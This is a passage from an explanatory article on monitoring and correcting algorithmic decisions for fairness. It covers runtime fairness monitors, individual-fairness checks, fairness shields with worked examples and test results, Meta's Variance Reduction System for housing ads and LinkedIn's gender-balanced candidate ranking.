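trigger abs(accepted.prob(given: group_a) - accepted.prob(given: ¬group_a)) > 0.1
```

For each applicant, the monitor receives two true-or-false values. The expression `accepted.prob(given: group_a)` is the share of group A that the bank has accepted so far. With the bank's 400 decisions, the trigger compares 0.60 with 0.45 and raises an alarm. The operators use the entire record by default, but they can be limited to a recent period, such as the last 30 days, which better reflects the current rule after the bank retrains its classifier.

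The trigger compares the observed rates and computes no confidence interval. To prevent false alarms early on, users can tell the monitor to start from a prior belief:

estimated rate = (accepted + γ · κ) / (applicants + κ).

Here γ is the rate expected in advance, and κ (unrelated to the bias threshold) is the number of imaginary applicants that rate is based on. Suppose the bank accepts the first two applicants from A and rejects the first two from B. The observed gap in acceptance rates is 1. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, the estimated rates are 14/26 and 12/26, a gap of 0.08, so the monitor raises no alarm.

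Baumeister and colleagues used these settings in a simulated hiring process. The monitor raised constant alarms from about the 85th time step when the company accepted half of the men and a fifth of the women, but raised none when it accepted half of each group. The alarms depend on the settings, and the method provides no formula for choosing them. In 2,000 simulated rounds of university admissions with 100 applicants each, the monitor raised 1,031 alarms under one combination of settings, even though the admissions procedure was designed to equalise acceptance rates. Baumeister and colleagues recommend choosing the settings by simulation.

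### What the monitors found in real data

COMPAS is a program that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Baumeister and colleagues replayed ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, in chronological order to find out how soon a monitor would have detected the disparity. They checked *equalised odds*, which requires groups to have similar rates of high-risk labels among those who reoffend and, separately, among those who don't.

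COMPAS predicts behaviour over two years, so the monitor could not confirm that any high-risk label was wrong until that time had passed. It then detected the gap less than a month after the first outcomes were known, and the gap stayed well above the threshold of 0.1. Baumeister and colleagues consider two years a small part of the time such programs stay in use, but the alarm would still have come too late for the defendants screened in those years. The new operators in FairMon shortened the half of the rule that concerns reoffenders from 30 lines to 13.

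FairMon can also read the European Union's public database of moderation decisions by large online platforms. Baumeister and colleagues examined the Google Play Store's decisions from December 2025. Software alone decided over 90 percent of cases in Italian and English throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80 percent but approached 100 percent at weekends. They conclude that language and the day of the week may influence how the store moderates content, and that the store may have too few moderators fluent in some languages. These rates can't confirm either explanation, because the German cases may have been of a different kind from the others. The rates also don't show which users are worse off, since that depends on whether people or software make better decisions.

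RTLola was faster than the databases SQLite and RisingWave in a comparison using simulated university admissions, even though RisingWave is designed for continuous updates. SQLite took more than 100 seconds to check conditional statistical parity for 500 applicants. Obtaining the data can take longer than checking them. Loading the 5.5 million moderation records from one day on Instagram took almost two hours, but requesting only the 380,000 relevant ones reduced this to eight minutes.

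### Similar treatment of similar people

Equal rates are compatible with arbitrary decisions about individuals. A bank that accepts half of each group by lottery satisfies demographic parity. *Individual fairness* requires that similar people receive similar decisions. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, define a version for a single run. For yes-or-no decisions, it says that for any two applicants i and j,

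if distance(i, j) ≤ ε, then decision(i) = decision(j),

where the distance measures how much the applicants' features differ. A monitor can check this version because it compares only real applicants from the same run.

Unlike the group measures, this rule can be checked without statistics. One pair of similar applicants who receive different decisions violates it permanently, so it is a safety property, and the monitor can report a violation with certainty. Suppose the bank rejects someone with an income of 31,000 euros and a credit score of 640. The monitor searches the record, finds that the bank accepted someone with 31,200 euros and a score of 641, and passes the pair to a human reviewer.

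A monitor that compares each new applicant with similar past ones has to store every past decision, because any of them could match the next applicant. A group monitor needs less memory because it can discard each applicant's data after updating its counters. If a bank deletes old applications for privacy reasons, it can no longer check new ones against them.

Searching a long record also takes time. The tool by Gupta and colleagues, *Clemont*, offers several methods:

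- It can compare the new applicant with every earlier one.
- It can sort older applicants into a searchable index, compare the new applicant directly with only the most recent ones, and rebuild the index at intervals.
- It can divide each feature into ranges, such as one-year age bands, and make exact comparisons only with people in the same or neighbouring ranges.

The direct comparison was the fastest with records of up to 49,000 people, taking less than a millisecond per decision. The other methods become useful with millions of records, depending on the number of features and how close two applicants must be to count as similar.

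Gupta and colleagues monitored classifiers on three standard datasets. One group of classifiers, trained without fairness measures, produced violations for 2.9 percent of the people in a German credit dataset, 23.2 percent in US census data and 55.4 percent in the COMPAS data. For another group, the figures ranged from 0 to 1.8 percent. Training for fairness generally reduced violations but did not always eliminate them.

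A high rate isn't proof of discrimination. A bank that lends only above a credit score of 640 has to treat applicants scoring 639 and 641 differently, and the more people apply, the more such pairs the monitor will find. The result also depends on who defines the distance. If it includes postcodes, for example, two applicants with the same finances may not count as similar because they live in different districts.

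## Correcting unfair decisions as they are made

After 400 decisions, the bank in the previous section had accepted 60 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B, although its rule allowed a gap of only 10 percentage points. Ten more acceptances from group B would have satisfied the rule. Someone with the complete record could choose the ten strongest applicants the bank had rejected from that group, but a program that intervenes during the run has to choose without information about later applicants. It may overturn decisions unnecessarily if it acts early, since later decisions might have closed the gap. If it waits too long, it has to accept or reject the last applicants regardless of merit.

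The fairness shields of Cano and colleagues, published in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in April 2025, settle this trade-off by calculating expected costs.

### The cheapest way to stay within the limit

The simplest of these shields supervises a fixed number of decisions, T, called the *horizon*. In every possible run, the bias after T decisions must be at most κ, though it may be higher before then. Among all shields that achieve this, the program looks for the one with the lowest expected total cost of overturning recommendations.

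Like the program that solves a safety game, this one works backwards. Let v(h) be the lowest expected cost still to come after the history h. If h already contains all T decisions,

v(h) = 0 if the bias is at most κ, and v(h) = ∞ otherwise.

For a shorter history,

v(h) = Σ P(x) · min { v(h, then x as recommended), v(h, then x overturned) + cost(x) }.

The sum is over every possible next applicant x, and P(x) is the probability that x comes next. Each x is described by a group, a recommendation and the cost of overturning that recommendation. When an applicant arrives, the shield compares the two terms in the braces and makes the decision with the lower cost. Because a violation has infinite cost, the shield never makes a decision that could make one unavoidable. A shield always exists, because accepting everyone or rejecting everyone gives both groups the same acceptance rate.

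A case with two applicants is small enough to calculate by hand. Each applicant is equally likely to come from group A or B. The classifier recommends members of A with probability 0.8 and members of B with probability 0.4, every change costs 1, and κ is 0.5. If both applicants come from the same group, there is nothing to compare, so the bias counts as 0. If they come from different groups, each group's acceptance rate is either 0 or 1, so the shield has to give both applicants the same decision.

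Suppose the first applicant comes from A and the shield accepts. The second comes from B with probability 0.5, and the classifier then recommends rejection with probability 0.6, which the shield has to overturn. The expected cost still to come is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The other cases work the same way:

| First applicant | Required decision if the second is from the other group | Expected cost still to come |
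|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | Accept | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| A, rejected | Reject | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| B, accepted | Accept | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| B, rejected | Reject | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

Overturning the first recommendation costs 1 and saves at most 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 later, so the shield always follows it. If the second applicant is from the other group, the shield matches the first decision. The expected cost of the whole run is

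0.5 × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28.

Without a shield, 28 percent of runs would break the rule. The shield changes one decision in each of those runs and none in the others.

The result changes if the first applicant is a borderline case. Suppose the classifier narrowly rejects someone from B, so that overturning the recommendation costs only 0.2, while a later change would still cost 1. Following the recommendation has an expected cost of 0.4. Overturning it costs 0.2 now and an expected 0.1 later, or 0.3 in total, so the shield accepts this applicant.

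Cano Córdoba describes the same choice near the end of a longer run, with 50 applicants and κ = 0.2. After 48 applicants, the company has accepted 12 of 24 from A and 17 of 24 from B, a gap of 0.208. The next applicant is from B, and the classifier recommends acceptance. If the shield accepts them, the gap rises to 0.22, and the shield must then accept the last applicant if they are from A and reject them if they are from B. If the shield rejects the 49th applicant, the gap falls to 0.18, and either decision about the last applicant will satisfy the rule. Suppose the classifier recommends half of A's applicants and 70 percent of B's, the last applicant is equally likely to come from either group, and overriding the classifier on that applicant has a cost of 1. Accepting the 49th applicant then has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6, so the shield rejects them only if the cost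 of overriding the classifier now is less than 0.6.

A guarantee for every run must hold even for unlucky sequences of applicants. Suppose ten people apply, κ is 0.05, and the first nine are all from group A. If the tenth is from group B, B's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 1, and A's rate must be within 0.05 of it, so the shield must have accepted all nine or rejected all nine. Cano and colleagues consider such lopsided sequences rare in most applications.

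### Counting instead of remembering

Applying the recursion directly is infeasible for realistic horizons. Each applicant belongs to one of two groups and is either accepted or rejected, so 100 applicants can produce 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) histories.

The bias, however, depends only on four counters, which record how many people from each group have applied and how many of them the company has accepted. If two histories have the same counts, the same future decisions lead to the same final bias at the same cost, so the program needs to calculate v only once for both. With up to 100 applicants, the counters have about 4.6 million possible combinations. Computing time and memory are proportional to this number multiplied by the number of possible inputs. With four counters, both grow roughly as T⁴, so doubling the horizon T requires about 16 times as much of each.

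Cano and colleagues computed a shield for demographic parity with a horizon of 100 in about one second, using 30 megabytes of memory. A shield for equal opportunity requires additional counters, partly because the true outcome becomes known only after the decision. Computing one with a horizon of 75 took 1.5 seconds but used 1.3 gigabytes.

The probabilities P(x) are usually estimates. Errors in them affect only the cost, but Cano Córdoba points out that this requires the estimates to give some probability to everything that can happen. If engineers give applicants from B zero probability, the shield does not specify what to do when one applies.

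Cano and colleagues point out that the recursion could also handle decisions that influence who applies next, but leave the details to future work. In that case, four counters would be enough only if the probabilities depended on nothing in the history beyond those four counts.

### Tests on four datasets

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on standard datasets: Adult (income in US census data), Bank Marketing, German Credit and COMPAS. They compared groups by race, gender or age. For each comparison, they trained one classifier without any method for encouraging fairness and four that each used a different one. They simulated 30 runs with and without shields, for values of κ from 0.05 to 0.2.

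Without shields, the classifiers exceeded the limit in 44 percent of cases for demographic parity and 65 percent for equal opportunity. With shields, no run exceeded it at the horizon. This follows from the theorem, so the results mainly confirm that the program was correct. They also support the claim about poor estimates, because the shields assumed that the classifier recommends half of each group, although only 11 percent of the people in the Bank Marketing data belong in the "accept" class.

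The loss of accuracy is more informative. The ranges cover all five classifiers and, where there are several, all groupings. A negative loss means that accuracy improved:

| Dataset | Demographic parity, κ = 0.1 | Demographic parity, κ = 0.2 | Equal opportunity, κ = 0.1 | Equal opportunity, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.4 to 2.5% | −0.1 to 0.8% | 8.2 to 11.7% | 4.9 to 10.9% |
| Bank Marketing | 6.5 to 8.7% | 2.8 to 3.9% | 1.6 to 3.3% | 1.2 to 2.8% |
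| COMPAS | −0.2 to 1.8% | −0.7 to 0.9% | 16.4 to 20.3% | 7.7 to 14.2% |
| German Credit | 0.3 to 3.5% | −0.2 to 1.1% | 52.3 to 60.5% | 24.6 to 37.6% |

For demographic parity, most losses were small, and they tended to be smaller for classifiers trained to be fair, which needed fewer corrections. Losses were much larger for equal opportunity. The largest, around 60 percent, came from comparing age groups in the German data.

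At κ = 0.1, the shields probably rejected nearly everyone, since their accuracy losses are close to those that rejecting everyone would cause. A simple calculation puts those losses, compared with a classifier trained without fairness measures, at about 12 percent on the Adult data, 3 percent on Bank Marketing, 16 percent on COMPAS and 60 percent on German Credit. Rejecting everyone satisfies equal opportunity perfectly because the acceptance rate for qualified applicants is zero in both groups.

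One likely reason is that the shield has to act before it is known whether an applicant truly qualifies, so its decision must be acceptable in either case. Consistent with this, half of the shielded runs for equal opportunity ended with a bias of at most about a fifth of the permitted maximum, compared with about two fifths for demographic parity. The method also requires the true outcome after every decision, which a bank doesn't learn for the applicants it rejects.

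### When fair quarters add up to an unfair year

A company that reports every quarter may also have to answer for its whole record. *Periodic fairness* requires the bias, measured from the very first decision, to be at most κ after every T decisions. Starting each quarter with a fresh shield doesn't guarantee this. A construction by Cano and colleagues gives the following figures for two quarters of 100 applicants, with κ = 0.1:

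| | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 90 (1%) | 0.09 |
| Second quarter | 89 of 90 (99%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0.09 |
| Both together | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.80 |

Each quarter satisfies the rule, but the gap over the half-year is eight times the limit because members of B mostly applied when the company was hiring almost nobody, and members of A when it was hiring almost everyone. Similarly, the university in the previous section accepted fewer women because they applied to the more selective department. In an even more extreme example from Cano Córdoba's thesis, two quarters with no gap combine into a half-year with a gap of 0.98.

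Nobody has yet shown whether a periodic shield with minimal intervention always exists. Cano and colleagues offer three practical alternatives, each guaranteeing fairness under its own assumption.

**Static-Fair** reuses the same finite-horizon shield in every period. Cano Córdoba proves that this works if the number of applicants from each group never changes, for example if 30 people from A and 70 from B apply every quarter. The gap in the whole record is then the average of the quarterly gaps, which all lie between −κ and κ.

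Even slight variation can break the guarantee. Suppose a company accepts two of three applicants from group A and one of two from group B, and in the next period accepts one of two from A and one of three from B. The gap in acceptance rates is 0.167 in each period, but over both periods the company has accepted three of five from A and two of five from B, a gap of 0.2.

**Static-BW**, short for "bounded welfare", is stricter and requires every group's acceptance rate to stay within the same fixed range in each period. The range can be no wider than κ, such as 0.4 to 0.5. A group's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates in each period, so it also stays within the range. The whole record is therefore fair, however the numbers of applicants vary.

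With few applicants, the range may be impossible to reach. If only two members of a group apply, their acceptance rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so it can't fall between 0.2 and 0.4. The guarantee therefore assumes that each group has at least 1/(width of the range) applicants in every period, which is ten for a width of 0.1. A period of 50 decisions includes at least ten members of a group about 96 percent of the time if the group makes up 30 percent of applicants, but only about 2.5 percent of the time if it makes up 10 percent. If either group has too few applicants in a period, the shield doesn't have to meet any requirement.

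**Dynamic** computes a new shield at the start of each period. It uses the same recursion but measures the final bias over the whole record. In the table above, at most 11 of B's 100 applicants could have received offers by the end of the second quarter. A Dynamic shield would therefore have had to limit A to 21 of 100, allowing no more than 20 acceptances in a quarter when the classifier recommended 89. The fairness of the whole record can thus depend heavily on when people apply.

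The Dynamic shield's guarantee requires that, however the next period turns out,

1/(applicants from A) + 1/(applicants from B) ≤ κ + (bias at the start of the period),

where both numbers count everyone since the first period. If the bias is zero and κ is 0.1, 20 applicants from each group are enough. The condition usually becomes easier to meet as the record grows.

An example adapted from Cano and colleagues shows why some such condition is necessary. Suppose κ is 0.05 and the company has so far accepted one of two applicants from A and 49 of 98 from B. The next 99 applicants all come from B, and one final applicant follows. If the final applicant is also from B, B's final rate must be within 0.05 of one half. If the final applicant is from A, A's rate changes to one third or two thirds, and B's must be within 0.05 of that instead. No acceptance rate for B satisfies both requirements,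 so no shield can guarantee fairness.

### How the periodic shields performed

Cano and colleagues ran the three periodic shields for ten periods of 50 decisions, 20 times for each setting, with classifiers trained without fairness measures. In each cell, the first figure is for demographic parity and the second for equal opportunity:

| Shield | Assumption held | Rule satisfied | Accuracy loss at κ = 0.1 |
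|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 0%; 0% | 95.7%; 100% | 2.0 to 8.5%; 3.0 to 62.1% |
| Static-BW | 43.8%; 4.1% | 83.1%; 56.4% | 6.0 to 11.9%; 3.2 to 10.7% |
| Dynamic | 100%; 49.8% | 100%; 100% | 0.5 to 2.1%; 2.3 to 14.3% |

The assumption behind Static-Fair never held, yet the shield almost always satisfied the rule. It fails only when who applies and what the company decides combine in an unlucky way, which is evidently rare when applicants arrive at random. Such combinations could be more common if groups tend to apply at different times of year, but the simulations didn't cover this case.

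Static-BW had the worst fairness and accuracy for demographic parity. Its smaller losses for equal opportunity are not an advantage, because they come from the many periods when its assumption failed and it stopped intervening.

The Dynamic shield satisfied the rule in every run and had the smallest losses for demographic parity. Its losses also declined in later periods, probably because each decision changes a long record less than a short one. It must repeat the whole computation at the start of each period, whereas the static shields compute only once. Cano and colleagues therefore recommend static shields for very fast decisions, such as choosing online advertisements, and Dynamic ones for banking.

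### Random corrections that grow with the bias

All these shields can alternate between not intervening at all and taking over completely. They are also not required to reduce a bias that is just within the limit. *Energy Shields for Fairness* describes *energy shields*, which intervene at random, with a probability that grows with the bias. They are designed to keep the record's bias within a tolerated range in the short term (a safety property) and to bring it to a narrower target in the long term (a liveness property).

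Suppose two companies bid the same amount for advertising space on a website, so each should get half the views. The website's algorithm picks the first company's advertisement with probability p = 0.65. If we call each such choice an acceptance, the target acceptance rate is 0.5. A shield that only enforces an upper limit of 0.6 does nothing until the rate reaches that limit. It then blocks every acceptance that would push the rate above 0.6, so the rate stays close to 0.6.

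An energy shield uses an *energy function* q that is zero at a chosen acceptance rate c, called the *pivot*, and rises on both sides of it. If the acceptance rate so far, r, is above the pivot, the shield turns each acceptance into a rejection with probability q(r) and leaves rejections alone. If r is below the pivot, it turns each rejection into an acceptance with probability q(r) and leaves acceptances alone.

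The pivot isn't the rate at which the process settles. At the pivot the shield never intervenes, so the algorithm's own preference pulls the rate away again. The rate settles somewhere between c and p, where the two influences balance. *Energy Shields for Fairness* proves that it converges to a target m with probability 1 exactly when

q(m) = (p − m)/p if p ≥ m, and q(m) = (m − p)/(1 − p) if p < m.

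In the example, q(0.5) must be 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23. The shield then rejects 23 percent of the acceptances proposed at that point, so the probability that the next decision is an acceptance is 0.65 × 0.77 = 0.5, the target. In the long run, the shield changes 0.65 × 0.23, or 15 percent, of all decisions. This is the minimum for any method, because reducing the acceptance rate from 65 to 50 percent requires changing at least 15 decisions in every 100.

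One function that meets the condition has its pivot at 0.4 and is q(r) = 1 − e^(−26.2 · (r − 0.4)²):

| Acceptance rate so far | Probability of changing an acceptance | Probability that the next decision is an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Below 0.5, the next decision is more likely to be an acceptance than the record so far would suggest, so the rate tends to rise. Above 0.5, it tends to fall. The proof of convergence formalises this:

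1. As r increases, the probability that the next decision is an acceptance never increases, so it equals r at only one point.
2. After t decisions, the next one moves the average by at most about 1/t. These steps become small enough for random fluctuations to die out.
3. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the steps are still large enough in total to bring the average to that point from anywhere.

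### How soon the rate becomes reliable

Convergence alone says nothing about the first thousand decisions. For these, *Energy Shields for Fairness* bounds the probability that the rate lies outside a tolerated range from L to U after t decisions:

P(outside) ≤ e^(−t · (m − L)²/32) + e^(−t · (U − m)²/32).

The bound applies once t is at least 4 divided by the smaller of the two distances from m, provided the range contains both the pivot and p. In the example, a range from 0.4 to 0.6 does not qualify, because the algorithm's own rate is 0.65. A range from 0.3 to 0.7 does, and the bound is then 2 · e^(−t/800), which falls below 5 percent after about 2,950 decisions.

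Adding up the bounds for all later moments gives an upper limit on the chance that the rate will ever leave the range again. After 10,000 decisions, this chance is less than 0.6 percent, even if the website runs forever. The bound overestimates the chance, particularly for short runs. When designing a shield, the program therefore calculates the exact probability of a violation for an initial stretch and uses the bound only for the rest.

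After a short initial period, a steeper energy function with the same pivot never makes violations more likely. The program can therefore sort candidate functions by steepness and use a binary search to find the gentlest one that meets the requirements. The time needed for the exact calculation grows with the square of the length of the initial period.

Engineers must also choose when the short-term requirement begins. After four decisions, the acceptance rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so no shield could keep it between 0.6 and 0.7. The paper suggests that a university might wait two years before assessing a shield's effect on admissions.

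### Two groups and changing classifiers

For two groups, r becomes the gap between their acceptance rates, and the energy function covers values from −1 to 1. If the gap in favour of A is above the pivot, the shield rejects some members of A whom the classifier would accept and accepts some members of B whom it would reject. With d as the classifier's own gap, the gap converges to m exactly when

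q(m) = (d − m)/(1 + d) if d ≥ m, and q(m) = (m − d)/(1 − d) if d < m.

Suppose the bank's classifier accepts 60 percent of A and 45 percent of B in the long run, so d is 0.15. To close the gap, q(0) must be 0.15/1.15, or 0.13. The shield then accepts 0.6 × 0.87 = 52 percent of A and 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.13 = 52 percent of B. If both groups are equally common, it changes about 7.5 percent of all decisions. That is half the original gap, because every change narrows the gap, either by rejecting someone from A or by accepting someone from B.

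Chance determines which applicants' recommendations an energy shield overturns. The shield receives each applicant's group and recommendation but not the cost of changing the recommendation, so it is as likely to overturn a clear recommendation as a borderline one. The finite-horizon shield can avoid this if the costs reflect the classifier's confidence.

The short-term bound is weaker for two groups than for a single rate, because the smaller group's rate takes longer to become reliable. The exponents shrink in proportion to that group's share of applicants, so if it makes up 10 percent, the bound requires ten times as many decisions as the single-rate formula does. The bound also allows for the chance that too few members of one group apply.

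The shielding method described so far requires engineers to know the classifier's acceptance rates. If they know only that there is a single, fixed rate, the shield can estimate it from the classifier's recommendations and adjust the energy function as it runs. The shielded rate still converges to the target, and in a simulation with p = 0.65, convergence took only slightly longer than when the rate was known.

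If the classifier's rate can change, for instance after retraining, an energy shield can no longer guarantee convergence to a single target. It can still keep the long-run rate between two limits L and U on either side of the pivot, provided that

q(L) = L and q(U) = 1 − U.

Suppose U is 0.6 and the classifier starts accepting everyone. Once the rate reaches 0.6, the shield turns 40 percent of these acceptances into rejections, so the next decision is an acceptance with probability 0.6 and the rate does not tend to rise further. The same reasoning applies at the lower limit to a classifier that rejects everyone. This protection requires a steeper function. With limits of 0.4 and 0.6, whenever the rate is at either limit, the shield has to change 40 percent of the decisions that would move the rate away from the pivot, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

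### Energy shields against the earlier ones

*Energy Shields for Fairness* compares the new shields with Static-Fair and Dynamic on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data. The test covers 18 combinations of dataset, grouping and training method, with 500 applicants in each run. The older shields had to keep the gap in acceptance rates within 0.15. The energy shield had the same limit for the short term and a long-term target of at most 0.075. The averages were:

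| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Gap at the end | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 of 500 |
| Static-Fair | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 of 500 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 of 500 |

The energy shield ended with the smallest gap, but it was also the only one set to reduce the gap below 0.15. Static-Fair came close with about as many interventions, because it enforces the limit again in every period without counting earlier decisions. An organisation that only has to stay within 0.15 would do better with the Dynamic shield, which did so with about a quarter as many interventions.

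One test compared the energy shield directly with older shields, using a single acceptance rate. The decision-maker's own rate was 30 percent, the tolerated range was 40 to 60 percent, and the long-term target was 49 to 51 percent. Older shields set to the tolerated range stayed inside it but remained near the edge. When set to the narrower target, they reached it but intervened much more, and the simplest of them overrode the decision-maker almost constantly. The energy shield moved the rate gradually from the tolerated range towards the target. It intervened more than the older shields did when set to the tolerated range, but less than they did when set to the target.

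Meeting the target in the long run doesn't guarantee meeting it in any particular finite run. In one of the 18 combinations, a comparison by gender in the German data, the energy shield changed fewer than one decision per run on average, and the gap was still 0.095 after 500 applicants. With probability 1, the gap would eventually settle within the target, but the theorem doesn't give a time by which this is certain. A company that must pass an inspection on a fixed day therefore needs a shield designed for a finite horizon.

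## Fairness corrections in practice and the objections to them

Researchers have tested fairness shields on standard datasets and in simulations. Meta and LinkedIn have used other methods to correct live decisions. Meta changed who sees certain advertisements, and LinkedIn changed the order in which recruiters see job candidates. Their experience shows how corrections affect paying customers and makes the main objections easier to judge.

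### How Meta steers its advertisements

An advertiser can target a housing ad at everyone in a city and still reach mostly one group, because Meta's software shows the ad to the people it predicts will respond. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing ads. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, it was the government's first case against algorithmic bias under that act. Meta settled immediately, paying a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and agreeing to build the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS).

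VRS compares two audiences. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's services in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is the people who have seen this particular ad. For both, VRS calculates each group's share of impressions, where an impression is one showing of an ad to one person. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences:

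variance = ½ · Σ |group's eligible share − group's actual share|.

If men account for 50 percent of eligible impressions and 40 percent of actual ones, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. To match the eligible audience, 10 percent of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men.

VRS steers delivery through the auction that decides which ad a person sees. The winner is the ad with the highest total value:

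total value = bid × predicted probability of a response + quality score.

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, a predicted response probability of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 0.25, so it loses to a rival ad with 0.28. If the housing ad has reached too few people from this viewer's group, VRS can multiply the bid by 1.2. That raises its total value to 0.29, and it wins. VRS can also lower bids for viewers from over-represented groups.

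A learned model decides whether to raise or lower each bid. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or gender. The summary must still contain some information about group membership, or the model couldn't steer delivery. Like an energy shield, VRS corrects gradually, and it guarantees nothing about any single ad.

### Targets and reported results

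The settlement's targets concern the share of housing ads whose variance stays within 10 or 5 percent. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set them out in three steps, ending in December 2023. The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays, checks the results with the department's consent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

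| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% of ads | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met every target for the wider set of ads with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got the same percentages. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but is weaker evidence that the totals were right.

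### What the targets leave out

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that Meta could meet these targets without showing housing ads to more people. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women. If a platform shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half the impressions and the variance is zero.

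The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Up to 19 percent of the larger ads may exceed the 10 percent limit for race. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, which Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in for housing ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all impressions. They say the settlement would allow Meta to exempt its largest advertisers, but they don't claim that Meta does so.

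To measure the effects of VRS, they bought 36 pairs of ads on Facebook. The two ads in a pair were identical, and each ran for 24 hours on a 20-dollar budget, but one carried the "housing" label that switches VRS on. Advertisers have to label real housing ads, so the pairs instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Half the pairs tested the effect on race and half the effect on gender.

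Without VRS, the variance for race exceeded 10 percent in all 18 tests. With VRS, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. For gender, it was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 tests without VRS. The exact variances are somewhat uncertain because Meta doesn't publish the eligible shares. Imana and colleagues estimated those shares from the average delivery of the ads with VRS, which almost guarantees that those ads look close to the target. The change within pairs is firmer evidence. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent of the hair product's audience without VRS and 43 to 44 percent with it.

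On average, VRS also reduced an ad's reach by 9.8 percent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 percent. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared lost viewers. Critics call this *levelling down* because it narrows a gap without making the disadvantaged group better off. The two ads in each pair ran on separate random samples of voters so that they wouldn't compete with each other, and rival advertisers may have bid differently for each sample. Repeating every test on three samples reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

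Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where no legal targets apply. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still made up 55 to 60 percent of its audience, so the correction was much weaker.

They also tried a simpler method, dividing the 20 dollars equally among four campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people from each group than VRS did with the same money. The loss of reach therefore results from Meta's design, since delivery can be balanced without it. But housing advertisers can't use this method themselves, because Meta forbids them to target by gender. Meta would have to divide the budget by sex and estimated race itself, which would use those attributes more explicitly than VRS does.

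Court oversight of VRS was due to end on 27 June 2026. As of its last update in November 2025, the Clearinghouse's copy of the docket listed no filings after January 2023, so no dispute over the targets seems to have reached the judge by then. Meta still requires advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads and restricts how they may target those ads, according to its *Special Ad Categories* page, which was updated in May 2026 and doesn't mention VRS. Now that the settlement's term has run out, it is unclear whether Meta still uses the system.

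### LinkedIn's corrected rankings

When recruiters search LinkedIn for candidates, a model ranks the results by each candidate's likelihood of a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a program that reorders the list so that its gender mix matches that of all candidates who meet the search criteria.

If a group makes up a share p of those candidates, then the first k places should include at least p · k of its members, rounded down, and at most p · k, rounded up. The program fills one place at a time:

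1. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the program picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from that group. If this applies to several groups, it picks the best candidate among them.
2. Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

Suppose 60 percent of qualified candidates are men and 40 percent are women. The best men score 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88, and the best women score 0.85, 0.82 and 0.70. The first two places go to men. The top three must include at least 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 women, rounded down to one, so the woman with 0.85 comes third. The man with 0.90 comes fourth. The top five must include two women, so the woman with 0.82 comes fifth, ahead of the man with 0.88.

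Geyik and colleagues prove that this procedure always respects the minimums for up to three groups. With four or more, two groups can need the same place, and one then falls short of its minimum. A more elaborate algorithm avoids this by revising earlier places. LinkedIn chose the simpler procedure because it was easy to build, was adequate for gender and kept the highest-scoring candidates near the top in simulations.

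In 2018 LinkedIn tested the program for three weeks with hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom received corrected lists. The share of searches that met the minimums rose from 33 to 95 percent. In a typical top 100, the more under-represented gender had been about 23 percent below its target share, and the correction reduced this shortfall to about 1 percent. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively didn't change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the program to all users of its recruiting product worldwide.

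The test is good evidence that the correction didn't put recruiters off. It doesn't establish that women benefited, because the reported totals cover all candidates and don't include hires.

### Equally qualified people, different outcomes

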